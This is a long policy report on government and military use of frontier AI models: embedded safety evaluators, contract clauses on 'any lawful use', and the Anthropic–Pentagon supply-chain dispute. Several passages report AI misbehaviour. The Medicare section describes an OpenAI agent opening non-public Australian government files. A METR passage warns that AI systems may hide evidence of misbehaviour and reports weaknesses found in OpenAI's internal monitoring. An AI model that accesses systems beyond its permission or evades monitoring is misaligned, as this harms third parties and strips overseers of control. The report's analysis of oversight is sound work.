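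Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, two Palantir executives and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. The Accord therefore covers the companies that train most of the models, but not some of the cloud companies and integrators that deliver them to soldiers.

Anthropic was the first to carry out its promise, giving six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems in October. It accepted that it could not veto METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication. Anthropic may still remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR can say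 publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table's terms for Anthropic come from Reuters. Its terms for OpenAI come from Apollo's and OpenAI's announcements, which Mowshowitz quotes and discusses in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
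| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, over four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
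| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's version falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal chat, and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Mowshowitz also says that no evaluator has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers who know the company from the inside made similar complaints,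 though they have a grievance because OpenAI had recently fired them.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can report it if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said.

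Evaluators' financial and business ties to the companies they assess are another problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own four conditions for an evaluator are financial and operational independence, expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Accenture does not seem to meet the independence condition.

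Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank does not choose its examiners and can't keep them away from its loan files. METR's staff at Anthropic are not allowed to see customer data. That rule is reasonable for private users, but because of it the most deeply embedded evaluator in the industry can't see what a government does with Claude.

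The Accord's other promises are still mostly plans. Officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and will "aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027. OpenAI has said its November agreements support its Accord commitments, so it may count those evaluators as its auditors.

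The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, has four leaders, including the Director of National Intelligence and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. These two are unlikely to press the companies for an audit of how their own agencies use the models.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australia was the injured party in this case, not the customer, and had not asked the agent to do anything. OpenAI's disclosure was one of a series of admissions that followed the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, counts 80 incidents that in his view showed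 a loss of control.

OpenAI did not know for at least six weeks that its agent had opened Australian government files. After finding out, it took at least ten more days to tell the Australian government, which learned of the incident twelve weeks after it happened. The delay before discovery is more worrying than the delay in notification, because a reporting deadline does nothing to shorten it.

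Tests before release would not necessarily have caught this. METR has argued since January 2025 that such tests are inadequate for managing risk because models can be dangerous before they are released. In October 2026 it warned that AI systems may start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should therefore protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. That month, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported that they had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of attempts to defeat it.

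Outside investigations of incidents are possible but have been limited so far. For the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially got two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as much worse than a human researcher's. These details come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026); the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

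Developers have a fair argument for limiting access, since every outsider with inside knowledge is another possible source of leaks. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

Disclosure would probably work less well where a government is the customer. OpenAI could identify and notify the owner of the Medicare portal. But if an intelligence service uses a model to assemble a file on an innocent person, the developer may never see the file, and the service has little reason to tell the person. Secrecy rules may also forbid anyone who finds out from disclosing it. The victim of an accidental break-in can at least check its own computer logs, while a person on a watch list has no similar record to check.

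### What a model test shows about a customer's use

Tests of the public model are of some use to a government customer. If a model cheats on software tasks or attacks systems without being told to, a military unit should think hard before giving it access to its network. Results from versions without safeguards are especially relevant, because they show roughly what the model could do for a customer if the developer has loosened the safeguards for that customer.

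Unlike capability results, findings about safeguards don't carry over from the public model to the military one. If testers found that the public ChatGPT refuses 95 per cent of requests to track a private individual, they would still know very little about how often the less restricted ChatGPT Mil refuses them. Further training on military data could also change the model's abilities, and then the capability tests would need repeating too.

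No public evidence shows that any outside evaluator has tested a government-only or military-tuned version of a frontier model. METR's published evaluations cover general commercial models and developers' internal models. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, so it may have tested such a version in secret, but NIST's announcement does not mention these versions. A test may also be classified because its questions about weapons or cyberattacks are secret, even if it does not examine a classified use of the model.

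Even a test of the right version would leave out most of what determines whether a use is harmful. If a model ranks intercepted messages by how suspicious they look, an evaluator could measure its error rate on sample messages. To judge the real use, the evaluator would also need the actual messages, the threshold at which an analyst acts, the time the analyst has to check each result, and the rules on whose messages the agency may read. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about untested settings from tests. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in the same NPR report that each step from a single model to a larger system and then to several agents adds new sources of variation to the result.

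The Pentagon does some testing of its own. But in March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists warned in *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* that developers still lacked a mature way to test models for high-stakes national security work, while the department's strategy called for a "wartime" approach to removing obstacles to testing and deployment.

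## Contract terms on permitted use

The law and the contract determine what a government customer may do with an AI model. The contract has unusual weight in the United States. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the rules on military AI increasingly come from agreements with individual companies rather than from statutes or regulations.

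### From usage policy to contract

Ordinary customers accept a developer's usage policy as it stands. A large government customer can negotiate exceptions, as the Pentagon did for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, or replace the policy with its own terms. The contract normally states which document prevails if two conflict. Where a contract term overrides the usage policy, the policy does not apply.

The type of agreement determines what a developer can do if the government breaks the terms. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard clauses and a set procedure for disputes. Under that system, a contractor who disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money later. The July 2025 awards were instead "other transaction" agreements. The law on contract disputes does not cover these, so a developer has only the protections it negotiated.

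When OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks in February 2026, it did not say what type of contract it was, and Tillipman pointed out that nobody could judge whether the agreement's limits were enforceable without knowing the type. The documents that The Intercept later obtained in its lawsuit include an OpenAI contract amendment dated 27 February, filed with the paperwork of the July 2025 deals. If that amendment is the classified agreement, OpenAI is probably working under an "other transaction" agreement too, and its remedies depend on text that the public can't read.

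The terms also have to apply to everyone in the supply chain. "Flow-down" clauses require the main contractor to include certain terms in its subcontracts. When Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven system, Anthropic's rights over that use may have depended on its commercial agreement with Palantir, regardless of the terms of its own contract with the Pentagon.

A small company may also be unable to meet flow-down requirements. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law firm's commentary on a draft clause for civilian agencies, describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to vouch for its AI supplier's compliance with every government term, although its only agreement with that supplier is a standard online form it cannot negotiate.

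Even a developer with good contractual rights has few practical remedies for a breach. It can complain, claim compensation or terminate. Termination takes the model away from every user, including those who did nothing wrong, and comes after the harmful use has happened. It may not work at all in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. The people a model helps to watch or target have no remedy under the contract, because they are not parties to it.

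### The January 2026 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the Pentagon's negotiating position on 9 January 2026. The department issued three memoranda on AI and innovation that day, and Hegseth gave a speech on them three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the AI strategy memorandum, he told the under secretary responsible for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. This clause, which some contracts word as "all lawful purposes", lets the government customer use a model for whatever the law permits, with no further limits set by the developer.

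Hegseth's order went beyond the wording of contracts by also requiring the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Tillipman reads this as also covering technical safeguards, because a filter that blocks a lawful request limits a lawful military application as much as a contract clause does. Her reading seems right, though that passage of the memorandum does not mention filters.

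The memorandum also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery unless a statute imposes it. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the board as central to the plan. The board matters here because some contract terms refer to Pentagon policy, much of which the department can waive or rewrite. It can't waive the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches.

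No standard Pentagon clause on permitted use appears to be public. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies were for "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The article presumes that the seven companies other than OpenAI accepted the same terms as OpenAI, which is doubtful in Google's case because the reported wording of its agreement differs from OpenAI's.

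President Trump strengthened the government's position in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the agencies depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. The rule also covers companies that work only as subcontractors, and an agency can grant an exception for at most a year at a time.

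These provisions fit badly with a developer's right to refuse a use. A filter that blocks an analyst's request arguably prevents use of the system, and a developer that updates the filter overnight may have modified the system without approval. The government could read the provisions more narrowly, as meant to stop a company from switching off a model during an operation, which is a reasonable concern for an army. But a developer that wants to keep its contract has good reason not to test which reading the government prefers.

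NSPM-11 also forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts this with the administration's earlier directives, which had no such restriction. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, and the memorandum creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

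In October 2026 the Pentagon issued template contract language on a different subject, "unbiased" AI. Contractors may have to hand over their usage policies and explain their content moderation and safeguards. If an output appears to break the rules on accuracy or ideological neutrality, the contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. None of the published terms gives developers a comparable procedure for objecting to what the department asks a model.

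### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to apply the same principle to civilian agencies. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the company's "discretionary policies". Reuters' *US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports* (2026) noted that the draft mirrored measures the Pentagon was considering for its own contracts.

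The draft did not oblige companies to retrain a model or alter its weights, so they could have kept refusals trained into the model. They would have had to remove any filter added on top for policy reasons. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting usage policy.

GSA dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals in June, after companies objected. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the new draft limited the licence to the contract's purposes and to features the company already sold commercially. Under that wording, a company could keep its model's commercial safeguards unless they conflicted with the separate rules on ideological bias.

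GSA issued the final version of the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause is a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. Accounts of the final version do not report that the "any lawful" licence was restored. The clause still overrides a contractor's commercial terms where they conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

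Some of the final terms would help an overseer inside the agency. A contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens safeguards, and must offer reasonable means of human oversight and tracing. If the model works through several steps, a summary of the recorded steps must be available for audit, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports. All of this information goes to the agency, and an outside reviewer would receive it only if the agency chose to share it.

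Civilian agencies have narrower rights over a developer's model than the Pentagon demands for itself. GSA consulted the public twice, received more than 75 comments over the summer and changed its text substantially, while the Pentagon negotiated its terms privately with a few companies.

### What the released contracts show

Much of the discussion of the military contracts has relied on statements by the companies. Readers can now compare those statements with the contracts released to The Intercept, at least where the government left the text legible. Under all four July 2025 agreements, developers exchange briefings with the Pentagon, advise it on how to adopt their models, and take part in tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible AI.

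The relationship is closer than an ordinary software sale, which could help or hurt oversight. Engineers who take part in exercises learn much more about military uses than a company that only sells the software would, but they also gain a professional interest in making those uses work.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February allows its engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run US operations around the world. The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received for Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks.

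Two of the released documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts included in the release by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. Even if so, the drafts show that model refusals came up in the negotiations, which is consistent with Hegseth's order to use models without usage policy constraints.

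Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies military uses of data and machine learning, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits developers say they place on use. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans answered that the signed agreement contains the company's published limits, which prohibit use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. The redactions make it impossible to tell from the documents alone who is right.

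### Three sets of terms

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each said they oppose the use of their models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Their terms differ in how firmly they exclude these uses and in who decides whether a particular task counts as one.

Anthropic wanted explicit bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and reportedly wanted to keep the power to enforce them. According to Anthropic, its Pentagon contracts had never included either use. After it refused to sign an agreement for classified networks without the bans, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that can exclude a supplier from government work.

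OpenAI has published excerpts from its contract, which allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and weapons. After a public backlash, the company announced an amendment on 2 March. Under the text on OpenAI's page, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The parties also agreed that this prohibition covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the use of personal data bought from companies.

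The Information, a technology news site, revealed Google's terms for classified work in April. Google has not published the contract, but eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* repeats the main passages.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Sought by Anthropic; the Pentagon refused | In force since February 2026, amended in March | Agreed in April 2026 |
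| Is the text public? | No, only reported | In part: OpenAI published excerpts | No, only reported |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since March, no intentional surveillance of Americans | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | Must not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Same wording as for surveillance; it also covers target selection |
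| Changes to safeguards | Not known | OpenAI says it runs and updates them itself | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Right to refuse a use | Reportedly wanted to enforce its own limits | None in the published excerpts | None: Google may not "control or veto" lawful operational decisions |

OpenAI's ban on autonomous weapons applies only where some other rule already requires human control. One of those rules is the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Trump in June ordered the department to update within 90 days and review every year. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed. If the full text does this clearly, a weaker directive would not loosen the contract, but the published excerpts do not settle whether it does.

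### A million phones

Suppose a Pentagon security office wants to protect military bases in the United States. It buys a year of location records from a commercial broker, covering a million phones, all in the country. It loads the records into a frontier model and asks for a list of people whose movements look suspicious. The records contain no names, but a phone's location at night usually shows where its owner lives. The model returns a list of 400 phones, and analysts begin to look up the owners.

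US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users (Laperruque, 2026, *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*). If only 1 per cent of those users were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans.

Under an "any lawful use" clause with no other limits, the only test for a search of purchased data is whether it is legal. The government maintains that it may buy such data. An expert quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) said that the law does not currently prohibit analysing it in bulk with AI. Opponents have a serious argument, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant. But according to Laperruque, no independent court has ruled on purchased data, and the executive branch has never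 published its reasons for thinking such purchases constitutional. For now, then, a search counts as "lawful" if the government's own lawyers have approved it.

Whether Anthropic's terms allow this would depend on whether it is "mass" domestic surveillance. The office could say that it wanted only 400 people, and that a million phones are well under 1 per cent of those in the country. Anthropic could reply that the model had to examine the movements of a million people to find the 400. Anthropic has the better argument, since most people understand mass surveillance to mean searching everyone to find a few. Laperruque thinks that bought data was central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If the contract let Anthropic enforce its limits, Anthropic would decide whether to allow the search and would probably refuse, but it would first have to learn that the search was taking place.

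OpenAI's original wording forbade only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The security office could easily add constraints, such as a written purpose, a one-year limit on the data and a rule that only trained analysts may see the list. The search would then be constrained in the ordinary sense, although the model would still go through the records of a million people. An OpenAI spokesperson gave a stricter reading in a statement carried by TechYes, saying that the system cannot collect or analyse Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". That reading would rule out the search, but the published clause does not contain those words.

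The March amendment is much stronger on this example because it expressly mentions bought data. Asking a model to flag people in the United States by their movements looks like tracking them "intentionally." The office could still claim that it was looking for foreign agents and that the Americans in the data were incidental, as the government generally says of Americans whose data it buys in bulk. That argument had some force for the prayer app, since most of its users probably lived abroad, but it has much less when every phone is in the United States.

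The office could also argue that "surveillance" means collecting data, so searching data it already owns does not count. Laperruque notes that the government has long taken this view of communications gathered without a warrant, even when officials deliberately search them for a particular American. The amendment covers the "use" of bought data, which should defeat the argument. But the public excerpts do not define "tracking" or "monitoring", and the ban opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman thinks this phrase probably leaves the interpretation to the government. On an ordinary reading, the amendment forbids the search, but the office would have grounds to argue otherwise.

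OpenAI's agreement excludes the NSA, but the NSA could perhaps get the list by asking the security office to run the search. Laperruque asks whether anything prevents this, and what happens when intelligence staff belong to a joint task force that has access to the model. The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that outsiders could not confirm the exclusion because OpenAI had not released the contract.

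Google's wording is the easiest to satisfy. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" may apply only to autonomous weapons or also to surveillance. If it covers both, the contract may require no more oversight than an analyst checking the 400 phones. If it covers only weapons, the office still faces only a statement that the system "should not" be used for mass surveillance. Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If Google's filters blocked the request, the government could ask the company to adjust them.

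In all three cases the security office makes the first decision, and under OpenAI's and Google's terms it may well make the only one. A developer that disagreed would have to discover the search, object and perhaps start a dispute lasting months or years. By then the office would have its list, and the 400 owners might not know it existed.

### Are contracts a substitute for law?

Tillipman objects that procurement was never meant to answer such questions. Legislators debate a statute in public, and it binds every agency and company until they change it, whereas the parties to a contract can rewrite it whenever they agree. OpenAI's terms changed within days, after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic and a boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. She also objects that public pressure, rather than a formal legal review, prompted the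 change, and that Altman announced it by posting an internal memo on X.

Laperruque suspects that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" remove much of the protection that the March amendment appears to give, and he reasonably asks OpenAI to say which kinds of mass surveillance it thinks the law now allows. If OpenAI thinks the law allows none, it disagrees with the Pentagon and should say so. A contract that permits "all lawful purposes" has to explicitly exclude any kinds that OpenAI thinks are legal.

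OpenAI argues that its critics pay too much attention to the contract's text. It says it does not have to rely on the customer's promise because it controls the safeguards. It also claims that its contract gives better guarantees than earlier agreements, including Anthropic's original one. Tillipman accepts that technical controls, unlike a contract, could prevent a misuse as it happens. She asks which would prevail if OpenAI's safeguards blocked something that the "lawful purposes" clause allowed, and the published excerpts do not specify this. Altman has told his employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions."

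Google has said it remains committed to a public and private consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". In that statement, Google repeats the qualifier that critics object to without explaining what oversight would be appropriate. The Pentagon declined to comment on Google's agreement, according to PYMNTS.

The administration's case is about who should control military decisions. It accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". NSPM-11 makes the same argument more calmly, tracing military accountability from the democratic process through civilian leaders to the people who carry out a mission. This is a strong argument against letting a company's executives decide how an army fights, since nobody elected them and they could just as easily refuse a use that most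 citizens support. But it is an argument for rules made by elected legislators, and Congress has not decided whether an agency may search a million people's movements without a warrant. Until it does, an "any lawful use" clause gives the executive branch the most freedom where the law is least clear.

Contracts have some value while there is no legislation. OpenAI's amendment restricts the use of purchased data more explicitly than any statute its critics cite, and the parties agreed on it in days, whereas a law might take years. But it binds only OpenAI's customer, and only in its use of OpenAI's models. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." A security office whose request is prohibited by OpenAI's clause could try the same request on xAI's Grok, whose terms for classified networks are not public.

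## What happened when a developer refused the terms

Of the four companies that won Pentagon awards in July 2025, only Anthropic refused to let the department use its model for all lawful purposes. The company lost its place on the military's classified networks, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government's response was legal.

### The ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's policy for this work was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations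 and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

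Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. The press quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential.

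Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The designations and the removal

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a caterer at an army base from using Claude for its accounts.

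The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day. According to the brief that Anthropic (2026) later filed in Washington, the company did not receive one of the underlying determinations until 19 March.

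On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all of the department's systems within 180 days. By then the Treasury, the State Department and several other civilian agencies had started to cut off Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and the company estimated that the restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

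Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. Judge Lin blocked the government's actions under the first statute on 26 March, but on 8 April the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

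The Pentagon therefore kept replacing Claude. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. That would meet the department's 30 September deadline, reported by Mondaq, for ending all its activities involving Anthropic. Michael also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

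### "Adversary" and "any person"

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws have similar purposes but define supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passed in 2010 for the Pentagon | Passed in 2018 for executive agencies generally |
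| Who may cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate the product |
| Safeguards before exclusion | Consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, notify Congress | Give the supplier advance notice, show that no less restrictive measure is available |
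| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |

Both statutes would clearly apply if a foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in a router. They are much harder to apply to an American company that openly tells the Pentagon its model will refuse certain requests. Such a company is hard to call an adversary under § 3252. It is certainly a "person" under § 4713, but a court must still decide whether openly restricting a product counts as manipulating it.

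Rosen, who directs Oxford University's programme on cyber and technology policy, notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the government had previously used § 3252 against suppliers with links to foreign adversaries, such as the Chinese company Huawei. Rosen adds that the Pentagon could simply have ended Anthropic's contract or invited new bids.

### The California ruling

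On 27 August, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on nearly all its claims. She held that Anthropic did not meet § 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

The government's evidence consisted almost entirely of Michael's memorandum. He had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's executives testified in written declarations that they could not access a model after delivering it, and the government produced no evidence to contradict them. It then argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivery. But it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust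 the company.

Lin did not believe the government really feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

On free speech, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" when they announced the measures, and Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum as one reason for the higher risk. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term privately. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for years, and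 that nobody there had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this did not help the Pentagon, because banning private companies from dealing with each other goes well beyond choosing a supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test that gives the government more freedom.

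Lin also considered the procedure unlawful. The government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before announcing the measures, although a short exchange could have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access. The Pentagon admitted procedural errors under § 3252, and its records did not describe what less intrusive measures it had considered. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

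### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September in No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that § 4713 was broader than § 3252 and did not require a hostile motive. They did not say that Lin had misread § 3252.

The case depended on the word "manipulate" at least as much as on "any person". Anthropic argued that a list beginning with sabotage covers only malicious acts. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" as merely declining to allow something. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's view that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case. The majority's reading has some basis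 in the text, because Congress applied "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. She argued from the statute's wording and legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Her objection is strong because software companies routinely restrict what their customers may do. The statute also requires the Pentagon to show that no milder measure would work, which could have answered her objection. But the majority accepted Hegseth's judgement on that question too, so the requirement did little to narrow the law in this case.

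The appeals court's majority found "ample support" in the evidence for the Pentagon's decision, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once refused tasks that government users requested. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that one agency's researchers had met such refusals, and that the Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

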